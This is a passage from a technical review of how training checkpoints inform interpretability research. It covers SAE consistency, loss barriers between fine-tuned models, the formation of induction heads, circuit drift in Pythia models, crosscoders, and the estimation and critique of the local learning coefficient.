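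Using more SAEs helped only a little. With nine of them on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical SAE still appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features had clear meanings. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its nearest counterpart in the other SAE responded to something unrelated.

The overlap depends on how researchers build and train the SAE. It fell as they added features and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose mainly used a newer design that keeps a fixed number of features active. An older design, which penalises the total size of the activations, was more consistent. Earlier studies of GPT-2 that used the older design and fewer features found over 90 per cent overlap.

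Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way of dividing up activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses. The model's weights and history were the same throughout, so all the disagreement came from the SAEs. Checkpoints of the model might show which features stay stable during training, but they can't remove this disagreement. Comparing several SAEs at least reveals it. An auditor who searches one SAE for a feature related to deception and finds none can't conclude that the model lacks one, because an SAE trained from another random start might have contained it.

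### Text classifiers that generalise differently

Checkpoints played a larger part in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), which Saphra co-wrote. The study examined text classifiers fine-tuned from the same language model, BERT. For each task, the runs differed only in data order and the random starting weights of the final layer. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The classifiers did similarly well on ordinary test sentences but differed on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. For example, "The dog was scared by the cat" doesn't follow from "The dog scared the cat", but a model that only compares words may classify it as following.

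The researchers then asked how these models were arranged in the loss landscape. They took two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂, and measured the loss at points on the straight line between them. The height of the barrier is the most by which the loss rises above a straight-line average of the losses at the two ends:

B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α from 0 to 1 of [L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − αL(θ₁) − (1 − α)L(θ₂)]

Two models are linearly connected if there is essentially no barrier between them. Grouping the models by a measure based on these barriers gave two clusters. Models in the smaller cluster tended to rely on which words the sentences shared. Those in the larger cluster were more sensitive to grammar but used other shortcuts. Models that judged whether two questions were duplicates also formed clusters that predicted how they would generalise.

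Juneja and colleagues suspected that different runs had become trapped in separate basins, regions of low loss with barriers between them. Saphra writes in her essay in The Gradient that they had to rule out another explanation: the cluster that generalised worse might have been an earlier stage of training, which some runs were slower to leave. To check, the team looked at several checkpoints from the duplicate-question runs. Models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly connected to it as training went on, which supported the idea that they were trapped. But some models near the boundary moved to the better cluster, so slowness may account for part of the difference.

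This is a good example of the evidence claim, because two accounts fitted the finished models and the checkpoints helped to distinguish between the accounts. It is weaker support for the history claim, because the checkpoints helped to explain why the runs differed, which is a question about training. Specially designed sentences had already shown which shortcut a given classifier used. The team could also have trained the finished models for longer to see whether they changed cluster, though that too would have been a study of learning.

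### What a loss barrier shows

Barriers could also help auditors if they reliably showed that two models use different mechanisms. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) studied this in image classifiers in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. They count two models as mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input, such as a different background, leave the loss of both unaffected. This definition compares which parts of the input the models rely on, so two models that both ignore the background could count as similar even if they recognise shapes by different internal computations.

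Lubana and colleagues added a small box to each training image, in a position that depended on the correct label. A model trained on these images relied on the box, while one trained without boxes used the picture itself. The researchers easily found curved paths of low loss between the two models, so such a path isn't evidence that two models share a mechanism. Straight paths crossed a barrier of high loss, even after the neurons were reordered to match. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that when a barrier remains after reordering, the models always use different mechanisms. They show this for a simplified network with one hidden layer and support it with experiments on larger networks.

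They acknowledge that the converse is false, and a linear model shows why. Let the prediction be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and suppose that x₁ and x₂ both equal the right answer in every training example. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both fit the training data perfectly, as does every point on the line between them, because the two weights always add up to 1. There is no barrier between the two models, but one uses only x₁ and the other only x₂, so their predictions will differ on any new input where x₁ and x₂ differ.

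Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning requires only one earlier checkpoint. Lubana and colleagues trained classifiers on images of which 60 per cent had the box, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without it. The models still relied on the box after ordinary fine-tuning at a moderate learning rate. Their accuracy was 98.4 per cent with the box in the right place but 23.6 per cent with it in a random place. Another method pushed the weights across a barrier and trained the model to represent images similarly with and without the box. It raised accuracy with a randomly placed box to 73.4 per cent.

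A barrier between the original and the fine-tuned model is some evidence that fine-tuning changed what the model relies on. If an auditor finds no barrier, the model may still be using the old shortcut, or it may have switched to another that is equally easy to learn. To find out which, she would have to move the box and see whether the model's predictions change.

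## What checkpoints show about how mechanisms form and change

Research on how circuits form in language models largely began with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022). The Anthropic team could already work out from the weights how induction heads operate in small transformers with no multilayer perceptrons. They couldn't do this for large models, so they looked for indirect evidence in how models change during training. They followed 34 transformers through training and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times.

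### Induction heads and in-context learning

Every attention head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each earlier position, and it attends most where the two match. In the sequence A B C A B, a head in an earlier layer has recorded at C that B came before it. The key at C therefore matches the query from the second B, so the induction head attends to C and copies it.

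Olsson and colleagues asked whether induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, which they define as a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They scored this as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th, averaged over many texts. In models with more than one layer, the score rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, then stayed there. Since the loss is a negative logarithm, a score of 0.4 means that the right token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed during the same period. A one-layer model never formed any and didn't learn much in context.

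Individual predictions changed as this explanation implies. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, the models became much better at completing the repeated phrase "The Dursleys". They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Induction heads formed at about the same time as in-context learning improved, but something else could explain the timing. The models might have learned something more general in that window, such as how to combine layers, which then made possible both induction heads and other mechanisms that produced most of the improvement. For large models, there were also only 15 checkpoints, so the timing could be compared only coarsely.

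To test this, the team changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. In these "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at position j with the key at the position before it:

k̃ⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

Training sets s, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. The key at C can now contain information about B without help from an earlier layer, so one layer is enough for an induction head. If induction heads drive in-context learning, one-layer models should now acquire it and deeper models should acquire it sooner, and both happened.

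This result supports a claim about what caused the jump, which ablating a finished model can't do. If ablating the heads removes in-context learning, the finished network depends on them, but that dependence may have developed long after the jump, as the rest of the network adjusted to the heads. If ablation changes little, other heads may be performing the same function. Changing when the heads can form helps distinguish whether the heads cause the jump or learning to combine layers does. The jump should move with the heads if they cause it. If learning to combine layers causes it, the jump should stay where it was and shouldn't happen at all in a one-layer model.

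A weakness of the experiment is that smeared keys could help mechanisms other than induction heads, because they give every head easy access to pairs of neighbouring tokens. Olsson and colleagues also warn that larger models may have further sources of in-context learning, and that the mechanism could change later in training even if the score doesn't.

Finished models could have supported part of their conclusion. In small models without multilayer perceptrons, ablating the induction heads at the end of training removes almost all in-context learning, and anyone could compare finished one-layer models with and without smeared keys. But ordinary models with two or more layers all finish with about the same in-context learning score, and an analyst couldn't tell from that score that over 75 per cent of it appeared in one short window of training.

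### A sharp change made of gradual parts

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the sudden jump means that a network finds the whole circuit at once. The study used two-layer transformers trained on a very simple task. Each sequence showed two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then a third image of one of the same two characters. The network had to give the matching label. Labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so memorising them didn't help. The networks soon learned to choose one of the two labels in the sequence, which made them right half the time. After a long plateau, their accuracy rose quickly to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed.

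The researchers then trained new networks with a method they call clamping. From the first step of training, they replaced some activations with the ones a working component would produce and let the rest of the network learn as usual. When they supplied only the attention to the previous token, the change was as sharp as before. When they supplied everything the first layer does, it took about 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. When they supplied the whole matching operation, so the network only had to learn to copy the label to the output, the loss fell smoothly from the start.

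They concluded that three parts probably interact to produce the sharp change: the first-layer head that copies the previous token, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label. A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose a network must learn three numbers whose product equals 1, with the loss

L = ½(1 − abc)²

The slope of the loss with respect to a is −(1 − abc)bc, so a can improve quickly only if b and c are already large. If all three start at 0.1, the slope's magnitude is about 0.01. If a starts at 0.1 but b and c are held at 1, the magnitude is 0.9, about 90 times larger, and a approaches its final value along a smooth curve. When all three have to grow together, the loss hardly changes for a long time and then drops suddenly.

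The same three parts explained why some datasets delayed the change. More kinds of character slowed only the matching, and more labels slowed only the copying. Someone with only the final weights could identify all three parts but could not learn that copying, which researchers had often assumed was easy, was one of the parts delaying the rest. Ordinary checkpoints would not have settled this either, because the parts develop together in a normal run.

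Singh and colleagues also ablated heads in the finished network. Removing the strongest second-layer head lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and removing any other one made almost no difference. The heads were redundant, since the strongest alone reached 98 per cent accuracy and so did all the others together without it. Removing one head at a time would not reveal this, but an analyst could discover it without checkpoints by also testing heads on their own. However, the finished network showed no sign of what the first-layer heads did early in training, when they reduced the loss by contributing directly to the output. Removing that direct contribution at the end of training lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

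Mathematics can partly explain why induction heads form when they do. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a modified transformer trained on a minimal task. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional part of the space of all weights, and found in experiments that only three of those dimensions account for the formation of an induction head. For long contexts, the time this takes grows roughly with the square of the context length. This prediction could not come from studying one finished network, though so far it applies only to a very simplified setting.

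### Grammar in masked language models

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues (2023) tested the role of a structure by suppressing it while the model was learning. They trained versions of BERT, a masked language model, which predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. In such models, some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. When the model has to predict "nests" in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head may attend to "ugly" and another to "builds". They measured this structure by how often attention correctly links a word to the one it depends on. They measured grammatical ability separately, using pairs of sentences in which only one is acceptable English.

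The loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The attention structure appeared abruptly as this drop began, and grammatical ability improved abruptly only after that. The order was the same in all three runs. The abrupt changes also appeared on continuous measures, which is evidence against some researchers' suspicion that sudden improvements of this kind come from pass-or-fail measures such as accuracy.

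To find out whether the ability depends on the structure, the team added a term to the loss:

L = L₀ + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here L₀ is the ordinary loss, and γ is the sum of the largest attention weights between each pair of grammatically connected words in the text. A positive λ penalises the structure and a negative one encourages it. Penalising it throughout training prevented the jump in grammatical ability and made the model worse at predicting words. Encouraging it throughout helped at first but made the model worse later.

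An analyst who compared only finished models might have dismissed the attention structure as a side effect, because among models trained from different random starts, those with more of it were not better at grammar. Ablating the specialised heads in a finished model does more damage than ablating other heads, but Chen and colleagues consider this weak evidence, for the same reason that Saphra gave about switching off single neurons.

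However, the penalty experiment doesn't fully separate the structure's role in learning from its use in the final model. The penalty stayed on until the end of training, so the final model was still discouraged from attending to grammatically related words. It may have done badly because it lacked information from those words when tested.

Experiments that lifted the penalty partway through are more informative about learning. Models penalised for only the first 3,000 steps later predicted words better than ordinary models, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Chen and colleagues propose that the attention structure competes with another useful strategy. When the structure is suppressed, this strategy shows up as an earlier drop in the loss, at around 6,000 steps. Models penalised past that point did worse and had lasting difficulty forming the structure.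 The final weights of an ordinary run reflect only the outcome of this competition, and the team had to change the training to detect the competition itself.

### Mechanisms that change after they form

A circuit can also change long after a model has learned the task. In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Kendiukhov (2025) says that researchers should ask both how a circuit works and which other circuits it competed with and replaced. He compares studying only the finished model to an autopsy.

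In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for such changes in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the finished models, some heads detect that John appears twice, and a second group uses this to direct attention away from John. A third group, the name movers, then attends to Mary and copies her name to the output. Other heads help by lowering the probability of John.

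The heads that filled these roles kept changing. In the model with 160 million weights, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Another was the main head that continued sequences, for instance by raising the probability of "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this role late in training, just as a head in the last layer took it on. Performance on the tasks hardly changed. Each head's behavior was also scored directly, so the swaps can't be explained by automated methods picking different circuits in the same model, which Bayat Makou and colleagues found can happen.

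The algorithm was much more stable than the heads that carried it out. For each step, the team divided the effect of ablating the heads responsible by the effect of ablating every head that could influence that step. This ratio was mostly above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that produce the answer, and it didn't shift dramatically when heads swapped roles. This is encouraging for people who study finished models, since the algorithms they find may also hold for earlier checkpoints or after more training.

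This evidence is limited because the team worked out the algorithm from finished models and then looked for it at earlier checkpoints, so for some steps a large part of the computation could have changed without their noticing. They also say that algorithms may be less stable for more complex tasks, which a model could solve in more ways. The team could identify the algorithm from the final weights, but nobody could have known from those weights that it had been stable.

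Heads can also change the kind of computation they do. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models. A function vector is an activation that represents a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and adding it to a model's activations can make the model do the task without any examples. To find the heads that carry it, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then inserted each head's average activation from correct prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

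Induction heads and function-vector heads barely overlap. In seven of the models, no head ranked in the top 2 per cent on both measures. Yin and Steinhardt then ablated each kind while sparing heads that also scored highly on the other measure. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads harmed the models' ability to learn a task from ten examples about as little as removing random heads did, while removing function-vector heads harmed it substantially.

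This result doesn't contradict the smeared-key experiment, because Olsson and colleagues measured something different, the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In the larger models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more for that fall than function-vector heads did. But the result does count against the broader idea that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning in every sense. Evidence from training had encouraged that idea, and correcting it took ablations of finished models.

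The checkpoints showed that many function-vector heads started as induction heads, which the ablations couldn't show. These heads' induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction. In the finished models, function-vector heads usually still score higher on induction than 90 per cent of heads, which hints at this history but doesn't show which mechanism came first. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, but so far the only evidence is the order of events. A direct test would be to prevent those heads from performing induction during training and see whether they still become function-vector heads.

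A mechanism may also disappear. Singh and colleagues cite a 2023 paper, also led by Singh, which found that in-context learning can fade if training continues for long enough. They suggest that this happens when a task has several competing solutions. For example, if a character always had the same label, a network could read the label from the context or memorise it, and one solution could replace the other. Grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training data later begins to generalise, is another case of one solution replacing another. A finished network that no longer learns in context may contain no trace of having done so. That matters little for an audit of the network's current behaviour, but it would matter if a developer released an earlier checkpoint of the same run.

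### Matching features between checkpoints

Features are harder to follow through training than heads, because a feature's direction can rotate as the weights change, while a head stays in the same place in the network. Training a separate SAE on each checkpoint would produce separate lists of features, with no reliable way to match features between them. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* by using a crosscoder, a kind of SAE trained on the activations of several checkpoints at once.

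For a given token, let hₜ be the activations at checkpoint t. Leaving out a constant term, the crosscoder approximates them as

hₜ ≈ Dₜ z

The list z gives each feature's activity and is the same for all checkpoints, while each checkpoint has its own dictionary of directions, Dₜ. The third feature in z therefore corresponds to the third column of every dictionary, even if its direction changes. Training penalises active features in proportion to the length of their columns, so if a feature is useless at some checkpoint, its column there shrinks almost to nothing. The researchers could then treat a column's length as the feature's strength at that point in training, and they checked this interpretation with linear probes.

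They applied the method to one middle layer in each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights, using 32 of the 154 checkpoints. Some features were present at random initialization, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Before that, the models were mainly learning how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow which. Some features formed abruptly and others gradually. Most of these lasted for more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints.

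In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token arose first, mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features and features that depend on the wider context mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Induction features respond at the second A in a pattern such as A B A and help to predict B. Among 100 features from the smaller model, those that a language model rated as more complex tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31.

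The dates for induction features are much later than those for induction heads. Step 10,000 is about 21 billion tokens into training, while Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads in most Pythia models emerge soon after 2 billion. These dates may not conflict, because the two studies measured different things. A head that can copy any token might form early, and features for particular kinds of repetition might develop much later in the layer that Ge and colleagues examined. Either way, "when induction forms" is ambiguous unless one specifies a head or a feature.

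They also connected features to the task of choosing the right verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk". Three of the features were each the largest contributor at different points in training, much as the roles of attention heads changed in the study by Tigges and colleagues. A few dozen features were enough to disrupt or restore the model's performance.

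An ordinary SAE on the final checkpoint could have found many of the features that matter for this task, and ablation could have confirmed their importance. But they couldn't have shown the order in which the features formed, or separated features that formed during training from those that SAEs find even in random networks. The crosscoder's list of features still depends on how the researchers built and trained it. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with different random starts disagree, and crosscoders could have the same problem. A crosscoder also matches features by the inputs on which they are active, so if a direction gradually came to respond to different inputs, the crosscoder could record this as one feature fading while another grew.

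## The local learning coefficient: definition, estimation and examples

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a single number that measures how freely a network's whole set of weights can vary before the loss rises. Researchers can use it without first choosing an attention head or feature to follow through training. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defined it and showed how to estimate it for networks with millions of weights. The estimate requires one set of weights, the loss function and a sample of data, but no record of how the weights were trained. Training history matters only when researchers repeat the estimate at many checkpoints to look for changes.

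### Why neural networks are singular

A tiny network might multiply its input x by a weight a and then by a weight b, so that its output is abx. If the correct output is always x, every pair of weights with ab = 1 gives no error, including (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1). These pairs form a curve, and the weights can move along it without changing the output, a property called degeneracy.

Statisticians call a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and every small change in the parameters has a measurable effect on the predictions. Formally, the second condition says that the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. All other models, including neural networks, are singular. For example, if a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the network's predictions. A solution that uses fewer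 neurons leaves more weights free, so how degenerate a network is depends on what it has learned.

For a regular model with d parameters, the standard measure of complexity is d/2, whichever solution the model has found. Hoogland (2025) explains in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* that classical theory also predicts that the error on new data grows with the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. Networks with a billion weights often generalise well, although this prediction implies that they should generalise badly. The parameter count is also the same at every checkpoint, so it can't reflect any change during training.

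Curvature varies between solutions, but it has other faults. If the tiny network's loss is (1 − ab)², the curvature across the valley of perfect solutions is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), although both pairs compute the same function. The curvature along the valley is zero, so the usual formula for the volume of low-loss weights around a minimum fails, because it divides by the square root of the product of all the curvatures. Curvature also can't distinguish different degrees of flatness. The second derivatives of w⁴ and w⁶ are both zero at w = 0, but w⁶ is much flatter.

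### Volume near a minimum

Lau and colleagues instead ask how quickly the volume of good weights shrinks as the standard for "good" becomes stricter. Let w* be a local minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss exceeds the loss at w* by less than ε. As ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the LLC, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and c is a constant. Watanabe found this form for the whole space of weights, and Lau and colleagues adapted it to the neighbourhood of one minimum. When m is 1, λ is also the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the permitted error halves.

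Three simple losses show how this works, with every weight restricted to the range from −1 to 1.

- **L = w².** The loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2). So λ = 1/2 and m = 1. If ε is 0.0001, 1 per cent of the range qualifies.
- **L = w⁴.** The interval now has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. For the same ε, 10 per cent of the range qualifies.
- **L = w₁²w₂².** This is the loss of the tiny network when the right answer is always 0 and x² averages 1. Either weight can vary freely if the other is zero, so the good weights form a cross. Its area is 4√ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε), which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For the same ε, it covers 5.6 per cent of the square.

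An ordinary two-dimensional bowl, w₁² + w₂², has λ = 1, and less than 0.01 per cent of the square qualifies. A lower λ means a larger share of nearby weights have almost as low a loss.

When the loss is a product of even powers, as in these three examples, λ is 1 divided by the largest exponent, and m is the number of weights with that exponent. Other losses need a change of variables first. In 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved that a suitable change always exists, but finding one for a large network is intractable. For (1 − ab)², however, setting u = 1 − ab turns the loss into u², so λ is 1/2 at every perfect solution, where counting parameters would give 1. The LLC is the same at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) because a smooth, reversible change of variables stretches small volumes by a limited factor, which changes c but not λ.

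Mathematicians have worked out exact values of λ for a few families of models, including deep linear networks, which apply one matrix of weights after another with no nonlinear function in between. In randomly generated examples, Lau and colleagues found that λ fell as these networks became deeper, even though the number of weights rose.

### The free-energy trade-off

Singular learning theory connects this volume to learning through an idealised Bayesian learner. The learner starts with a prior φ, a probability distribution over all possible weights. After n examples with average loss L(w), it gives each set of weights a probability proportional to φ(w) exp(−nL(w)), known as the posterior. The total for a region of weights is

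Z = ∫ exp(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw

and the region's free energy is F = −log Z. The learner assigns more probability to regions with lower free energy.

Weights near w* contribute little to Z if their loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n, because the exponential makes their share tiny. Z is therefore roughly exp(−nL(w*)) times the volume V(1/n), which shrinks like n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives Watanabe's approximation:

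F ≈ nL(w*) + λ log n

The next term, −(m − 1) log log n, is much smaller. The earlier formula for comparing a simple solution with an accurate one is the difference between two such free energies.

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.0110 and λ = 50, while solution B has a loss of 0.0100 and λ = 200. At n = 1 million, the free energy is about 11,691 for A and 12,763 for B, so learning favors A. At n = 10 million, it is about 110,806 for A and 103,224 for B, so learning favors B. The two free energies are equal when 0.001n = 150 log n, near n = 2.2 million.

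The switch is sudden. Probability depends exponentially on free energy, so the odds shift from 150 to 1 for A, about 5,400 examples before the crossing, to 150 to 1 for B, about 5,400 examples after it. The learner moves from one solution to a quite different one over less than half a per cent of the data. The smaller terms in the formula would shift the crossing point, but the switch would be about as sharp. This is a phase transition in Watanabe's sense, which is why the theory appeals to people who study abrupt changes in training. Regular models have λ = d/2 everywhere, so two solutions of the same regular model could never trade accuracy against λ in this way.

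Gradient descent moves a single set of weights, so an abrupt change between two checkpoints isn't necessarily a Bayesian transition. In an online discussion, Murfet said that for a change during training to have an underlying Bayesian transition when n is large, the main requirement is that the later solution has a higher LLC than the earlier one. If both the loss and the LLC fell, the later solution would be better on both counts, and at large n the posterior would not have concentrated on the earlier one.

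### Estimating the coefficient of a real network

Rearranging Watanabe's approximation gives λ ≈ (F − nL(w*)) / log n, but nobody can compute F directly for a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues replace F with an average over random samples.

They begin by localising the posterior. The samples should come only from the neighbourhood of w*, but a sharp boundary is hard to enforce, so they add a penalty that grows with the distance from w*. They also temper the posterior, which means multiplying the loss by an inverse temperature β, set to 1/log n. The resulting distribution is

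p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. For a million examples β is about 0.072, so the learner is as uncertain as if it had seen only 72,000. This temperature comes from a result that Watanabe published in 2013. At β = 1/log n, the average of nL over the tempered distribution matches the free energy in its two leading terms, so a single sampling run can replace the integral. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the penalty leaves λ unchanged under suitable conditions on γ, but they have not proved it.

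They draw the samples by stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. Starting from w*, the sampler repeats the step

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (δ/2)[nβ∇L(wₜ) + γ(wₜ − w*)] + √δ ξₜ

Here δ is the step size and ξₜ is a list of random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. The loss gradient pushes the weights downhill, the penalty draws them back towards w*, and the noise makes them explore. Each step uses a small batch of data and costs about as much as an ordinary training step. After discarding the early samples, the researcher computes

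λ̂ = nβ [average loss of the samples − L(w*)]

If the solution is highly degenerate, the noise mostly moves the weights in directions that don't matter, and the loss barely rises.

The formula works for two of the simple losses. Without the penalty, the average of w² under exp(−nβw²) is 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is exactly 1/2. The average of w⁴ under exp(−nβw⁴) is 1/(4nβ), so the estimate is 1/4.

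### Choosing the settings and spotting a bad estimate

The multiplier nβ makes the estimate sensitive to small errors. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000, so an error of 0.001 in the average loss changes λ̂ by about 72. In practice, researchers also have some freedom in choosing the temperature. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) lists β among the estimator's adjustable settings, along with the sample size and γ.

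Lau and colleagues found that the step size was the most important setting. If it is too small, the sampler doesn't get far enough from w* and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors raise the estimate or make the sampler diverge. They recommend a check from an older sampling method that rejects steps with large numerical errors. The step size is about right if that method would have accepted 90 to 95 per cent of the steps, and should be reduced if it would have accepted fewer. Larger networks usually need smaller steps and more of them. For deep linear networks with about 100 million weights, they took 50,000 steps with δ = 2 × 10⁻⁸ and kept only the last 10 per cent.

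The penalty has to be strong enough to keep the sampler near w* but weak enough not to dominate the loss. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes choosing γ so that the samples cover the minimum being studied but not its neighbours. With L = w², the penalty changes the estimate to nβ/(2nβ + γ). If γ equals 2nβ, the estimate falls from 1/2 to 1/4, so the minimum appears as degenerate as that of L = w⁴.

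Many failures leave visible signs:

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is still rising at the end of the run | The sampler has not settled, so the estimate is too low | More steps |
| Undefined values, or an estimate far above d/2 | Steps too large | Smaller steps |
| A negative estimate | The sampler found weights with a lower loss than w* | Smaller steps, a shorter run or a larger γ |
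| A low acceptance rate in the check | Numerical errors | Smaller steps |

In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) estimated the LLC of individual attention heads in a small transformer and found that plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values without any obvious warning. They recommend a version that adapts the step size for each weight, partly because it fails in an obvious way when the steps are too large.

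Hitchcock and Hoogland also tested five samplers on deep linear networks, using solutions they had constructed so that they could calculate the exact LLC. Lau and colleagues had already reported accurate estimates on such networks with up to 100 million weights, but they compared each estimate with the lowest LLC of any perfect solution, which is only a lower bound on the LLC of the solution they were measuring. Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD's runs diverged at the step sizes where it was most accurate. The adaptive version was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked solutions in the right order.

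No theorem explains why these samplers work as well as they do. Existing proofs that SGLD converges assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows too fast for these proofs when N is greater than 1. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore regard the success of local sampling as an open theoretical problem.

### Objections to the estimates

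The definition of the LLC assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, but training checkpoints rarely are. Suppose a checkpoint has a loss of 0.0110 and the sampler finds nearby weights with an average loss of 0.0105. With a million examples, the estimate would be about −36, which can't be a volume exponent because it is negative. A stronger penalty keeps the sampler closer to the checkpoint, but then the result depends more on the penalty.

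*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a different measure of local volume that avoids what it calls an "ad-hoc localizing term". It can replace the training loss with KL divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. If researchers compare nearby networks' predictions with the checkpoint's, the divergence is zero at the checkpoint, so the checkpoint is a minimum by construction. The method also needs far fewer samples. But with KL divergence, it measures the volume of weights that behave like the checkpoint rather than the volume of weights with a low loss.

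Sampler settings can distort relative LLC values as well as absolute ones, although the usual reply to worries about these settings is that only relative values matter. When Lau and colleagues studied image classifiers with unknown LLCs, they kept the settings fixed within each set of experiments and compared the estimates with one another. This removes differences caused by changing the settings, but the same settings may suit some checkpoints better than others. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that plain SGLD gave accurate estimates for less degenerate solutions and consistently low ones for the most degenerate, so comparing a checkpoint of each kind could exaggerate a real difference. Researchers can reduce this risk by checking that a change in the LLC still appears under other reasonable settings.

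Another difficulty is that the theory's results hold as n goes to infinity. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that the approximation relies on exact degeneracy and can be very inaccurate with finite data and many weights. For example, the loss 0.0001w² + w⁴ has a true LLC of 1/2, because the quadratic term dominates very close to zero. But the estimator gives about 1/4 until n reaches the billions, because the loss is approximately w⁴ at any coarser scale. For a learner with a million examples, 1/4 is arguably the more useful number, since it describes the weights that remain plausible given the data. However, it describes the network at a particular scale, so researchers should report the n and β they used.

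### Gradient descent and simple functions

The free-energy formula describes Bayesian learners, while developers train networks by gradient descent. Researchers can still use the LLC to describe a checkpoint, because the volume of nearby low-loss weights does not depend on how training reached them. The difference matters when they use the formula to predict which solution training will find. Hoogland accepts that the Bayesian model leaves a gap, and proposes deriving predictions from it and testing them on networks trained by gradient descent.

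Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, thinks this objection is minor because gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling in practice. One commenter disagreed, pointing out that networks that could learn a general method for modular addition sometimes memorise the answers instead. The commenter argued that explaining this requires treating gradient descent and Bayesian sampling as different processes.

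Skalse's main criticism is that a solution with a low LLC need not represent a simple function. According to the theory, a Bayesian learner with enough data favours low-LLC solutions among those with equal loss. To conclude that the learner will generalise well, one must also assume that these solutions represent simple functions. Skalse described a polynomial-fitting model with 15 parameters in which, he argued, a more complex polynomial had the lower LLC. Murfet wasn't sure that this example worked, but agreed that such models exist.

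Lau and colleagues give a clearer example in reply. A model has one weight w between 0 and 1, and its output is

f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x)

where f₁ returns its input unchanged and f₂ is a random lookup table. If f₂ is the right answer, the best weight is 0 and the squared error near it grows like w¹⁶, so λ = 1/16. If f₁ is right, the best weight is 1 and the error near it is quadratic, so λ = 1/2. The lookup table is far more complicated to describe, but this model can represent it with much less precision in its weight. The LLC measures how hard a function is for a particular model to implement, and this can differ from how long a description the function needs.

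Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived, because the weights of a real network define a computation rather than merely blending two ready-made functions. Skalse agrees that a low LLC almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, but objects that the theory doesn't prove it. He would rather study the map from weights to functions directly, because there is evidence that many more settings of a network's weights produce simple functions than complex ones. The commenter who had raised modular addition replied that this is close to what the LLC captures, since both measure how much of weight space leads to a given result.

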